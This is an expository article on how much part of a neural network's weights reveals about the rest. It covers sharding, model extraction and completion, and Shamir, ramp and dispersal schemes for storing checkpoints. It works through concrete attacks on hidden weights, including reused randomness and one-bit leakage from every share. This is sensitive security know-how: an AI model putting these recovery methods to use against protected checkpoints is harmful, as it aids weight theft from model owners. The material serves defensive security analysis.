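# What part of a model's weights reveals about the rest

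## What it means to learn a model from part of its weights

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large collection of numbers, its weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs on a body of examples come close to the desired ones. The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed function and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The network's architecture is the number of layers, their widths and the functions between them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment, and anyone who has a checkpoint and the architecture can run the model.

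An operator can spread a model's weights over several machines or organisations, or keep some of them in protected hardware, so that no single holder has the full set. Someone who holds a few of the pieces can learn anywhere from nothing to nearly everything about the others, depending on how the pieces were produced, how they are related and what else the holder knows.

### Why anyone divides a model

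Models are most often split because the largest ones do not fit on one machine. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes the usual arrangements. Pipeline parallelism puts consecutive blocks of layers on different machines. With fully sharded data parallelism, each processor stores a strip of every layer and fetches the other strips when it needs them. This second arrangement saves memory but does not hide any weights from a processor, since each one briefly holds the strips it fetches.

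Theft is another reason to ask what part of a model's weights reveals about the rest. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research institute RAND, treats the weights as the part of an AI system that carries its core intelligence. A summary of the same title from Irregular, a co-author's company, counts 38 distinct ways to attack them. Weights are also unusually easy to carry off, because a checkpoint is a single digital object. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is scattered across code, documents and people's heads and generally cannot be isolated as one object. If the owner splits a checkpoint and stores the pieces in different places, a thief has to break into several of them, unless one piece reveals the rest.

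Several parties can also split a model's weights to own it jointly. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), a DeepMind study, proposed giving each party some of the weights, so that nobody can run the model unless all of them consent. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* presents similar shared control as an alternative to publishing a model or keeping it private, though its version relies on secure hardware. The motive in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) is commercial, because strangers who pool their computers to train a model can only charge for its use if none of them can take a copy.

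### Shards and shares

A shard is a plain piece of the weights, such as the first ten layers or the left half of a matrix. Whoever holds it can read its numbers and run that part of the network. A share is a piece made by mixing the weights with random numbers so that fewer than a required number of shares reveal nothing about the weights.

A one-digit secret shows how the mixing works. Suppose the secret is 3. Its owner draws a random digit, say 8, and gives it to Alice. Bob gets 5, because 8 + 5 ends in 3. If the secret were 7, Alice's digit would have to be 2, and if it were 0, hers would have to be 5. Every possible secret goes with exactly one value of Alice's digit, and all ten values were equally likely, so Bob learns nothing about the secret from his 5. More computing power would not help him. Anyone who has both digits can add them and take the last digit of the sum to get 3. Shamir's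 scheme extends the idea to any threshold, the number of shares needed to rebuild the secret.

Despite the advantages of shares, people still use shards, mostly because computing on shares takes more resources. It requires secure multiparty computation, which *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024) describes as distributing a calculation so that no party gains more information than it is supposed to have. The DeepMind study rejected such methods for training large networks because of their computing and communication overheads. It used shards instead, whose security has to be tested empirically.

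### A network with two weights

Take the smallest network that one can divide:

$$y = w_2 \cdot w_1 \cdot x, \qquad w_1 = 2, \quad w_2 = 3.$$

A holder of the first shard knows that $w_1 = 2$, but $w_2$ could still be any number. If the holder then queries the complete model once, with $x = 1$, the output is 6. So $2w_2 = 6$, which gives $w_2 = 3$.

Someone who makes the same query without knowing either weight learns only that the product is 6. The pair (6, 1) computes the same function as (2, 3), so no query can distinguish them. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule for the networks it studies. A network behaves the same if the weights that enter a neuron are multiplied by a positive number $c$ and the weights that leave it are divided by $c$. In this example, $c = 3$ turns (2, 3) into (6, 1).

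When the weights are matrices instead of single numbers, the holder of the first shard can compute what enters the second layer for any chosen input. Each query then gives equations for the second layer's weights, and enough independent queries determine them. Jagielski and colleagues use this as the last step of an attack that starts without any weights. For a network with one hidden layer, they look for inputs at which a single neuron switches on or off, use the change in slope there to work out the first layer, and solve for the second by least squares. The attack assumes outputs at 64-bit precision and a hidden layer narrower than the input. They also prove that some networks need a number of queries exponential in their width, so recovery is not always as easy as in the two-weight case.

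### What an attacker may gain

Exact recovery means learning the missing weights themselves. Queries alone can't be used to determine the literal values. For example, the network $y = w_2 w_1 x$ computes the same function with weights (2, 3) as with (6, 1). A sensible definition therefore allows for changes that leave the function the same, such as rescaling a neuron or reordering the neurons in a layer, and measures the distance between the recovered and true weights after aligning them. But scale matters to someone who already holds some of the true weights. Combining the true $w_1 = 2$ with $w_2 = 1$ from (6, 1) gives $y = 2x$ instead of the correct $y = 6x$.

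Functional recovery means obtaining a model that behaves like the original, whatever its weights. The pair (6, 1) qualifies, and so does the one-weight network $y = 6x$, even though it has no $w_1$ or $w_2$ to compare with the original's. The usual measures are accuracy on the task, fidelity (how often the copy and the original give the same answer) and, for language models, perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A copy with high fidelity can still have low accuracy, because it repeats the original's mistakes.

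Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely retraining can reproduce a model's predictions. They repeatedly trained small image classifiers on the same labelled data, varying the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and the resulting models agreed on about 93.4% of test images. Fixing both sources of randomness raised agreement only to 93.7%. This is decent imitation, since the models were about 90% accurate, but an attacker who retrained on the victim's exact training set would still not get an identical model.

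Functional recovery is usually much easier than exact recovery. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks that infer weights from a chip's power consumption, and found that a working approximation took orders of magnitude fewer measurements than the exact weights. A guarantee that nobody can recover the original weights therefore offers fairly little protection. In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) formally define security against weight recovery, but call it too weak to be practically useful on its own because many attacks don't need the original weights.

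The remaining gain is a head start, which is the share of training that partial access saves someone who builds an equivalent model. The DeepMind study poses this as "model completion", where an attacker has some of the parameters and all the training data and must train the model back to its original performance. In many of the study's settings, this took about 40% as much training as the first run, a head start of 60%. The 40% is an upper bound, because a better method might need less. The type and position of the missing layers mattered more than their size, so the percentage of weights an attacker has is a poor guide to what they can do with them.

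Weights can give training a head start even when a test of the model's behaviour shows no sign of it. Long and colleagues stitched together a language model from shards that no longer fitted one another. Its perplexity was above 60,000, about as bad as that of a network with random weights. Yet fine-tuning it to a perplexity of 20 took roughly 60% of the compute that training from scratch needed.

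### Compared with what?

Suppose an attacker who has half of a model's layers builds a copy that is right 80% of the time. Whether those layers mattered depends on what the attacker could have done without them. The attacker could always have queried the finished model or trained a new one.

The black-box baseline is the accuracy an attacker reaches by querying a model without seeing any of its weights. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) measured it by placing an entire image classifier inside an enclave, a part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and releasing only the predicted labels. Attacks on models with some parts outside the enclave reached 3.76 to 3.92 times the baseline accuracy, and attacks with every weight exposed reached 4.24 times. The partial exposures therefore took the attacker 85 to 90% of the way from no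 weights to all of them, which an attack's raw accuracy alone would not have shown.

The baseline also changes as query-only attacks improve, so partial access can look more valuable than it is when compared with an old or weak attack. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recounts that Carlini and colleagues recovered a model's exact final layer through queries in 2024, without any training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a copy trained on a model's outputs can look poor at first and become effective after further training with reinforcement learning. *From Service Access to Capability Theft* (2026) describes reproducing much of what a proprietary AI agent can do, using only access to the service, by writing out the agent's procedures for a weaker agent to follow. That last result concerns skills rather than weights,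 but it lowers the value of stealing the weights.

The compute needed to train from scratch sets the other limit. Long calls a model unextractable if extracting a usable copy takes more compute than training a new one, since there is then no reason to use the partial weights. Below that limit, the amount of compute saved can vary. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) compares the compute needed to rebuild a locked model with that needed to pretrain a comparable one, and concludes that rebuilding takes a fraction that is not negligible. The copies were still improving when the largest budget ran out.

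Estimates of how hard it is to recover hidden weights apply only to the attacks somebody has tried. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) introduced TaylorMLP, a scheme that publishes the coefficients of a mathematical approximation in place of some of a language model's weights. Its designers replaced the hidden weights with random numbers and tried to relearn them from the original model's outputs, but the result was much worse than the original, with a perplexity above 250 compared with 12.72. Yang and colleagues later recovered the hidden parameters by attacking the scheme directly.

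### What the attacker has besides the pieces

The attacker usually has more than pieces of the weights. The safest assumption is that the attacker knows the architecture. Long and colleagues design for a setting in which the architecture, data and code are public, and Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker can infer the architecture. The attacker may also have access to a public base model that the owner fine-tuned to produce the protected one.

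An attacker can use training data instead of queries. One who knows that the two-weight network was meant to learn $y = 6x$ can work out $w_2 = 3$ from $w_1 = 2$ without querying the finished model. The data need not be the original set, but *Locking Pretrained Weights* reports that recovery is more efficient with text close to the provider's own. Outsiders generally lack such text.

Jagielski and colleagues rank queries by how much they return, from only a label, to scores for some or all of the possible answers, to the raw numbers behind those scores. If the two-weight network returned only whether $y$ is positive, the query $x = 1$ would leave every positive $w_2$ possible.

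Activations may reveal the most, and people who run a divided model together have to exchange them. For example, someone who holds $w_2$ and receives the activation 2 for the input $x = 1$ learns $w_1$ without access to the other shard.

### Why the pieces are related

Even with no queries, one piece can carry information about another, and the connection has three possible sources.

Joint training is the most general reason that part of a model's weights can reveal something about the rest. Training adjusts all the layers at once, so each comes to suit the others. Replacing one layer's weights with random numbers gives the later layers activations unlike those they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that if an owner trains a model on private data before dividing the model, private information has probably spread through all the weights, and no cut will separate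 it cleanly.

Two pieces share randomness when the same random number goes into both. Long and colleagues create this deliberately: at intervals, they apply a random transformation to one shard and its inverse to the neighbouring shard, so that the two cancel. In the small network, multiplying $w_1$ by 3 and dividing $w_2$ by 3 changes the weights from (2, 3) to (6, 1). The network still computes $y = 6x$, but combining the new $w_1 = 6$ with the old $w_2 = 3$ gives $y = 18x$. Someone who has seen $w_1$ both before and after the change can divide 6 by 2 to find the factor 3, then divide the old $w_2$ by 3 to correct it.

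If a model was fine-tuned from a public base model, an attacker can use the base's weights to estimate the missing ones. Suppose the base has weights (1.9, 2.9). The attacker can guess 2.9 for the missing $w_2$ and be off by only 0.1, without knowing $w_1$ or querying the model. Fine-tuning often changes weights only a little, so close approximations of much of what the owner hides may already be public.

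## Weights stored as threshold shares

In the one-digit scheme, losing either Alice's or Bob's digit destroys the secret. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, removed that weakness with a scheme that turns a secret into $n$ shares, so that any $t$ of them rebuild it and any $t-1$ reveal nothing. He began with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that it takes any six of them to open the cabinet. Ordinary padlocks would require 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, while in Shamir's scheme each scientist carries one number.

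### From a weight to three shares

The scheme works on whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is a prime, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by $p$. Weights are fractions such as −0.13, so the owner has to convert them first. In *A Neural Network Model Secret-Sharing Scheme with Multiple Weights for Progressive Recovery*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2022) add the largest absolute weight in the network to every weight, which makes them all non-negative, and then multiply by a power of ten. If the largest absolute weight is 0.5 and the owner keeps two decimals, −0.13 becomes 0.37 and then 37. Every converted weight is between 0 and 100, so the prime 101 is large enough.

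This conversion drops any further decimals. An owner who wants the exact checkpoint back can instead read the 16 bits that store each weight as a whole number from 0 to 65,535. The same algebra works in a finite field with 65,536 elements, and using that field keeps each share at 16 bits too.

To share the weight 37 among Alice, Bob and Carol so that any two of them can rebuild it, the owner does the following:

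1. Draw a random number from 0 to 100, say 58.
2. Form the line $f(x) = 37 + 58x \pmod{101}$, whose value at $x = 0$ is the secret.
3. Give Alice $f(1) = 95$, Bob $f(2) = 153 - 101 = 52$ and Carol $f(3) = 211 - 202 = 9$.
4. Erase the 58.

Alice and Bob can find the slope by subtracting their shares: $52 - 95 = -43$, which is 58 modulo 101. Going one step back from Alice's share gives $95 - 58 = 37$. Alice and Carol are two steps apart, so they halve their difference, $9 - 95 = -86$, to get the same slope of −43 and the same result of 37. Undoing the conversion gives −0.13.

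For a higher threshold the owner uses a curve with more random coefficients:

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_{t-1}x^{t-1} \pmod p.$$

Here $s$ is the secret, and any $t$ points on the curve determine the whole curve, including $s$. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, the curve is a parabola and five holders each get one point on it. The owner can add a sixth holder later by computing $f(6)$, without changing anyone else's share. Shamir also suggests replacing the shares from time to time with points on a new curve through the same secret. If the shares were replaced between the thefts, a thief who stole Alice's share last year and Bob's this year has points on two different curves and can't combine them.

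### Why one share reveals nothing

Alice knows that the secret weight plus the slope equals 95 modulo 101. A weight of 0 needs a slope of 95, a weight of 37 needs 58, and a weight of 100 needs 96. As in the one-digit scheme, each possible weight goes with exactly one slope, and all slopes are equally likely, so Alice learns nothing about the weight from the 95.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose a thief has $t-1$ shares and considers a candidate secret. The candidate adds a point at $x = 0$, and exactly one curve of the permitted form passes through the resulting $t$ points. If the candidate is the true secret, the owner had probability $1/p^{t-1}$ of drawing that curve. This probability is the same for every candidate, so the stolen shares were equally likely under every possible secret.

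The weights of a checkpoint are related to one another, so it's natural to worry that a thief could exploit these relations by looking at the shares of many weights at once. But this fails as long as the owner draws fresh random coefficients for each weight. Write $W$ for the whole list of $N$ weights and $Y$ for everything the thief holds, which is $t-1$ shares of every weight. Because the draws are independent, their probabilities multiply:

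$$P(Y \mid W) = \left(\frac{1}{p^{t-1}}\right)^{N}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $W$. The overall probability $P(Y)$ is an average of this same constant, so it has the same value, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(W \mid Y) = \frac{P(Y \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(Y)} = P(W).$$

The calculation holds for any $P(W)$, the thief's beliefs before the theft. The thief may already know that two layers are identical, or that almost all the weights are close to those of a public base model. *Security of Ramp Schemes* (Blakley and Meadows, 1985) states the guarantee as follows: shares below the threshold give an opponent no reason to revise an earlier guess. This does little to protect a model that was already easy to guess, because a thief who could estimate a weight from the public base before stealing the shares can estimate it just as well afterwards. The length of a share also reveals roughly how many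 weights the model has.

The owner has to generate new random numbers for each weight. If the owner reused the slope 58 for the next weight, Alice could subtract one of her shares from the other and learn the difference between the two weights. In a 3-of-5 arrangement each weight needs two random numbers, so a 140 GB checkpoint needs 280 GB of them. Blundo and Masucci prove a lower bound on the random bits that schemes for sharing several related secrets need, so some of this randomness is unavoidable in general.

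### What it costs to store the shares

A 140 GB checkpoint holds about 70 billion weights at two bytes each. With a 3-of-5 arrangement, the owner can lose any two shares and still rebuild the model from the other three, while a thief who steals any two learns nothing about the weights. Each share contains one number per weight, the same size as the weight, so each share takes up 140 GB and all five take up 700 GB.

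No scheme with perfect secrecy can make shares shorter than the checkpoint. If it takes three shares to recover the checkpoint, a thief with two can't rule out any possible checkpoint. The third share determines which one is correct, so it must be able to take at least as many values as there are possible checkpoints, which makes it at least as long as the checkpoint. Aureliano, Cohen and D'Oliveira (2025) add in *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* that this known limit depends on the length of the secret after compression. An owner who could compress the checkpoint to 100 GB without loss could make shares of 100 GB.

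Storage engineers use much less space, because they mostly want to protect files against disk failures. An erasure code adds some redundancy to a file and cuts it into pieces, so that a set number of them is enough to rebuild it. Michael Rabin's version, information dispersal, appeared in *Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance* (1989). Each piece is $1/m$ of the file's length, and any $m$ pieces suffice. With $m = 3$, five pieces of the 140 GB checkpoint take up about 47 GB each, or 233 GB altogether.

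Rabin's *Scheme for information dispersal and reconstruction* makes the pieces by dividing the file into groups of $m$ characters. Each piece has its own fixed list of $m$ multipliers. To compute one entry of a piece, the procedure multiplies the characters in a group by these numbers and adds the results. Anyone with $m$ pieces has $m$ equations for the $m$ unknown characters in each group and can solve them.

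Information dispersal and Shamir's scheme can use the same polynomials. Shamir's scheme puts the secret in the constant term and random numbers in the other coefficients. A dispersal scheme puts data in all the coefficients, which makes its pieces much smaller but also causes them to leak information about the data.

### What the smaller pieces give away

Suppose the 58 in the earlier line $f(x) = 37 + 58x$ is the next weight in the file (standing for 0.08) instead of a random number. Alice's piece is still 95, but she can now infer that the two weights add up to 95 modulo 101, which leaves 101 of the 10,201 possible pairs.

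The leak is worse if she also has a public base model. Suppose she estimates from it that the first weight is between 35 and 39 and the second is between 56 and 60. Of the 25 possible pairs, only five add up to 95. With the same estimates under Shamir's scheme, she would have five candidates for the first weight, and her share would not eliminate any of them.

If Alice suspects that the hidden model is one she already has a copy of, she can also check by computing her piece from that copy and comparing the two. Resch and Plank point out in *AONT-RS* that when dispersal uses fixed multipliers, repetition in the file produces repetition in every piece. A long run of zero weights, for example, would appear in Alice's piece as a long run of one value.

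Some erasure codes hide even less. In a systematic code, the first $m$ pieces are the original file cut into $m$ parts, and only the extra pieces mix the data. If an owner stored a checkpoint this way without encrypting it, three of the five holders would have plain shards.

Ramp schemes sit between dispersal and Shamir's scheme. In polynomial form, each curve carries $d$ numbers from the file and $t-d$ random ones, and each piece is $1/d$ of the file's length. Blakley and Meadows show how many of the $d$ numbers remain undetermined, in effect, once someone has $z$ pieces:

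$$u = \min\{d,\ \max\{0,\ t - z\}\}.$$

With a threshold of three and $d = 2$, each of the five holders stores 70 GB. One piece reveals nothing, because $u$ is still 2. Two pieces reduce $u$ to 1, so the thief has one equation for every two weights. Setting $d = 1$ gives Shamir's scheme, and $d = t$ gives plain dispersal.

Blakley and Meadows had modest uses in mind, such as storing a magazine's mailing list. In their example, the list fills 12 rolls of magnetic tape. A perfect 4-of-6 scheme would need 72 rolls, while a ramp scheme with $d = 3$ would need 24. A competitor who obtained three of the six pieces would learn something about the list, though probably not enough to use.

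That reasoning applies poorly to model weights. In the ramp schemes that Blakley and Meadows analyse, the stolen pieces rule out many possibilities but don't change the relative odds of the rest. If the secret is a random key, the remaining possibilities are all equally likely, so the thief has no basis for choosing among them. But if the weights resemble a public base model, the thief could have dismissed most of the remaining possibilities from the start. Counting undetermined numbers therefore overstates the protection. Krawczyk objects to ramp schemes more generally in *Secret Sharing Made Short*, because the significance of the leaked information is not easy to measure even though the amount is.

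### Encrypting before dispersal

Krawczyk's own method, from 1993, keeps the pieces small without this leak:

1. Draw a random key and encrypt the checkpoint with it.
2. Disperse the ciphertext (the encrypted file) into five pieces, any three of which rebuild it.
3. Split the key into five Shamir shares with a threshold of three.
4. Give each holder one piece of ciphertext and one share of the key.

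Only the key needs full-length shares, and a typical key is 32 bytes, so each holder stores about 47 GB plus 32 bytes. Krawczyk gives an example with the same 3-of-5 arrangement, in which five servers hold a confidential database, and puts the extra storage at 66%, compared with 400% for ordinary secret sharing.

Even a thief with the entire ciphertext and two shares of the key cannot decrypt it, because two shares contain no information about the key. Krawczyk proves the scheme secure by showing that anyone who could break it could also break the cipher. Suppose a program can determine, from two holders' data, which of two secrets the owner shared. Someone attacking the cipher could take a ciphertext, disperse it, pick two random numbers to serve as key shares, and run the program on the result. The random numbers have exactly the same distribution as real shares, so the program would work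 just as well and identify which secret the ciphertext contains.

The secrecy is now computational, which means that it holds only against attackers without enough computing power to break the cipher. A thief could store the ciphertext and wait for a better attack, whereas two Shamir shares will never be of any use. The difference is smaller in practice. Krawczyk observes that most implementations of perfect schemes also end up with computational secrecy, for example because they take their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed into a long sequence. An owner who produces 280 GB of random numbers this way relies on the same kind of assumption and also pays for 467 GB of additional storage.

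| Method, 3-of-5, for a 140 GB checkpoint | Each holder stores | Total | What two holders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir shares | 140 GB | 700 GB | Nothing |
| Ramp scheme, $d = 2$ | 70 GB | 350 GB | One equation for every two weights |
| Information dispersal | 47 GB | 233 GB | Two equations for every three weights |
| Encrypted dispersal | 47 GB and 32 bytes | 233 GB | Nothing, unless they break the cipher |

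Krawczyk's shares have length $|S|/t + |K|$, where $|S|$ and $|K|$ are the sizes of the secret and the key. Aureliano and colleagues later reduced this to $(|S|+|K|)/t$ by using part of the ciphertext in place of the random numbers that hide the key, and they proved that no scheme can do better under reasonable assumptions about the cipher. For a 1,024-bit secret and a 256-bit key in a 2-of-3 arrangement, a share shrinks from 768 bits to 640. For the 140 GB checkpoint, the reduction saves each holder about 21 bytes.

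Encryption doesn't have to slow writing much either. Resch and Plank built a storage system on a related method, which combines the key with a fingerprint of the ciphertext so that nobody can extract the key without enough pieces. The faster version wrote 109 MB per second, compared with 119 for plain dispersal. At 109 MB per second, the whole checkpoint would take about 21 minutes. However, Aureliano and colleagues note that other researchers have found the method's security guarantees weaker than those of Krawczyk's.

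An owner who doesn't mind the extra storage can skip dispersal and split only the key into threshold shares. *CryptoTensors* (2025), an encrypted file format for language models, is designed to protect against an attacker who has the whole encrypted file but no keys. It leaves key distribution to another system, which could use threshold shares. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes something similar for states that build artificial general intelligence together. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part (the proposal suggests nine countries), and decryption would require the consent of two thirds of them.

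None of these schemes limits what happens after the holders combine their shares. Whoever controls the machine that rebuilds the checkpoint can keep a full copy. In Shamir's example, a device for signing company cheques reconstructs the signing key from three executives' cards, then destroys it after signing. A language model has to stay in memory for as long as it answers queries, unless the holders compute on the shares directly, which takes far more computing resources.

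The holders also have to return their shares unaltered. If Alice reports 96 instead of 95, she and Bob will rebuild the weight as 39 instead of 37. Krawczyk described a variant that copes with altered shares, but Bellare and Rogaway (2006), in *Robust Computational Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals*, showed that the variant may not be secure if the cipher meets only his weak definition of security.

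### Shares that rebuild a better model as more people join

When a threshold scheme requires three shares, any three holders can recover the whole model, but two can recover nothing. Wang and colleagues wanted a gradual version that lets customers who pay more, or partners who contributed more to training, rebuild a better model. They give every holder a full copy of the network with some of its weights damaged, and the holders repair the damage by pooling their copies.

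They tested the scheme on VGG19, an image classifier trained on small pictures in ten categories. In each of the first three layers, they selected the 2% of weights that mattered most and split each one into shares with Shamir's scheme, modulo 40,009. They then shifted the selected weights in every copy by random amounts and hid the shares in the later decimal places. At each position, some copies contain a real share and others a dummy, and the more important holders receive fewer dummies. Holders who pool their copies can restore a weight if they have enough real shares of it between them; otherwise, they keep a damaged value.

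One tested arrangement had ten equally important holders, a threshold of three and six real shares of each weight. The designers scatter the six among thirteen candidate copies and hand out ten of these, so the ten holders together always have at least three real shares. By their formula, two holders can't restore any of the selected weights. On average, three can restore about 7% of them, five 41% and eight 91%.

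Wang and colleagues averaged 20 runs for each arrangement and found that accuracy began to improve once the number of holders reached the threshold. With all ten holders, the rebuilt model's accuracy was comparable to the original classifier's 91.16%. Wang and colleagues plot the rebuilt models' accuracies but don't list the numbers. Giving some holders more importance had little effect when too few of those holders took part.

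The method provides much weaker secrecy than applying Shamir's scheme to a whole checkpoint. In the standard VGG19 design, the first three layers have about 112,000 weights, so the method protects only about 2,200 numbers, and each holder can read the rest of the network. With fewer shares than the threshold, holders can't recover the exact values of the protected weights, but nothing prevents a holder from training replacements. Two holders can also locate most of the protected weights by comparing their copies, because the recovery procedure works by finding positions where the copies differ.

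*PrivDNN* (2026), which encrypts selected parts of an image classifier, describes a test for this. The attacker resets the hidden weights and retrains the network on a small number of labelled pictures. Retraining the whole network always worked better in these experiments than training only the missing weights. For VGG16, a slightly smaller relative of VGG19, *PrivDNN* recommends encrypting a relatively large part of the first two layers to make recovery difficult. Wang and colleagues protected 2% of three layers and did not try retraining. Their accuracies therefore show what holders get by following the recovery procedure, and a holder who retrained the network on some labelled pictures might reach considerably higher accuracy.

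## Shares that are related to one another

A thief with too few shares learns nothing as long as the owner draws new random numbers for every weight. If the owner reuses them, one holder's shares can reveal almost the whole model. The secrecy proof also assumes that the thief has a few complete shares from the same curve, so it does not cover a thief who gets a few bits from every holder.

### Random numbers used twice

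In the 2-of-3 example, the weight was 37, the slope was 58 and Alice's share was 95. Suppose the owner trains the model further and the weight becomes 40. If the owner makes new shares with the old slope, Alice's share becomes 40 + 58 = 98. She subtracts 95 and learns that the weight rose by 3, which is 0.03 before the conversion to whole numbers. Bob's share moves from 52 to 55 and Carol's from 9 to 12, so they learn the same thing.

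The slope cancels for every holder:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x) = (s_{\text{new}} + ax) - (s_{\text{old}} + ax) = s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}} \pmod p.$$

A higher threshold doesn't help, because the additional random terms cancel too. With a fresh slope, the difference between Alice's two shares would also contain the difference between the two slopes, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so she would learn nothing.

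An owner could make this mistake by restarting a pseudorandom generator from the same seed for each checkpoint. Knowing only how the weights changed can be enough for Alice to recover a private model. If the first checkpoint was a public base model and the second is a private fine-tuned version of it, she can add the changes to the public weights and obtain the private model exactly, without help from any other holder.

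Reusing one slope within a checkpoint is worse, because Alice then needs neither an earlier checkpoint nor a public model. If three weights are 37, 52 and 61 and the owner uses the slope 58 for all of them, Alice holds 95, 9 and 18, each of which is the true weight plus the same unknown constant, modulo 101. The constant has only 101 possible values, so Alice can run all 101 candidate checkpoints and keep the one that works. If the owner shares 16-bit numbers, there are 65,536 candidates, which is still few enough to test by computer. The same subtraction defeats masks that an enclave uses more than once.

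### A few bits from every share

Computers can leak information about the numbers they process through their power consumption or running time. Such a leak rarely reveals a whole share, but it may affect every holder. In 2018, Benhamouda, Degwekar, Ishai and Rabin formalised this threat as local leakage. In their model, as *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (Nguyen, 2026) describes it, the thief picks a function for each share and learns its output, which is limited to a fixed number of bits. The function can compute anything that depends on that share alone, such as its last bit or whether it is a square. The scheme is resilient if the outputs have nearly the same probabilities whatever the secret is.

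A result about disk repair shows why this threat is serious. In *Repairing Reed-Solomon Codes*, Guruswami and Wootters (2015) studied storage systems that put one point of a curve on each disk, much like the dispersal schemes described earlier. When a disk fails, the usual repair reads enough complete points to rebuild the whole curve, even though only one point is missing. Guruswami and Wootters found that reading a small part of many points can take far less data. The secret in Shamir's scheme is also a point on a curve, the one at $x = 0$, so an efficient way to repair a missing point is also a way to steal the secret, as *Nonlinear Repair of Reed-Solomon Codes* (2021) points out.

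The smallest case of the method has a secret of two bits, $p$ and $q$. The owner draws two random bits, $c$ and $d$, and makes a 2-of-3 scheme with the following shares. The symbol ⊕ means adding two bits and keeping the last binary digit, so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

| Holder | First bit of the share | Second bit of the share |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | $p ⊕ c$ | $q ⊕ d$ |
| Bob | $p ⊕ d$ | $q ⊕ c ⊕ d$ |
| Carol | $p ⊕ c ⊕ d$ | $q ⊕ c$ |

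Each holder sees two random bits, and any two holders can solve for $p$ and $q$. A thief can also recover the whole secret without a complete share, by learning one bit from each holder: Alice's second bit, Bob's first bit and the sum of Carol's two bits, which is $p ⊕ q ⊕ d$. Adding Alice's bit to Carol's sum gives $p$, and adding Bob's bit to the same sum gives $q$.

The effect is larger with more holders. Suppose the owner shares a checkpoint one byte at a time among 255 holders with a threshold of 128, using a finite field with 256 elements. A thief with 127 complete shares of a byte has 1,016 bits but knows nothing about the byte. A thief who instead takes one well-chosen bit from each of the 255 shares can recover the byte exactly, with about a quarter as many bits. Recovering the entire 140 GB checkpoint this way would require 17.5 GB from each holder.

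The well-chosen bit comes from a function called the trace, which *Optimal Repair Schemes for Some Families of Full-Length Reed-Solomon Codes* (2017) defines, for this field, as

$$\mathrm{Tr}(z) = z + z^2 + z^4 + \dots + z^{128}.$$

The trace is always 0 or 1, and the trace of a sum is the sum of the traces. The holder at position $\alpha$ leaks $b_\alpha = \mathrm{Tr}(f(\alpha)/\alpha)$. For any number $u$ in the field, the secret $s$ then satisfies

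$$\mathrm{Tr}(us) = \sum_{\alpha \neq 0} \mathrm{Tr}(u\alpha)\, b_\alpha.$$

The thief can compute every $\mathrm{Tr}(u\alpha)$ unaided, so the same 255 leaked bits give $\mathrm{Tr}(us)$ for eight suitable values of $u$. Those eight traces determine the eight bits of $s$.

Fields of this kind are risky even with few holders. Rebuilding a secret means multiplying the shares by known constants and adding the results, and addition in these fields works on each bit separately, as ⊕ does. As *List Recoverable Codes* (2025) notes, one bit from each of a threshold number of shares therefore gives one bit of the secret. The field with 65,536 elements, suggested earlier for 16-bit weights, has this weakness. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, a thief who can choose one bit from each of three shares can learn a weight's sign.

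### Which thresholds are safe

Addition modulo a prime carries from one digit to the next and wraps around, so this attack fails. Benhamouda and co-authors proved that, modulo a prime, one bit from every share reveals almost nothing if the threshold is at least 90.7% of the number of holders. Other researchers gradually lowered this to 66.8%. In 2026, Nguyen got it below one half, though Nguyen's explicit bound is only $10^{-14}$ below. *Improved Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (Sun and Wootters, 2026) independently got it below one half too. *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience* (Zhang, Wang and Kong, 2026) has since proved a bound of 48.9%.

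Benhamouda and his co-authors conjectured that a threshold set at any fixed percentage of the holders is safe, and nobody has settled this. According to Sun and Wootters, other researchers have proved it for most choices of the holders' positions on the curve, and Zhang and colleagues add that this proof restricts the size of the prime. But Nielsen and Simkin found a one-bit attack that works when the threshold is only around $n/\log n$ for $n$ holders, which is a vanishing fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows.

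Sun and Wootters prove that leaking any fixed number of bits per share is safe if the threshold is a fixed percentage above one half. Nguyen lets the number of bits grow with the number of holders, $n$. With a threshold of $(1/2 + \delta)n$, his theorem allows $\frac{\delta}{24}\log_2 n$ bits, rounded down. The constants are so small that, at a threshold of 75%, the formula reaches one bit only when there are at least $2^{96}$ holders.

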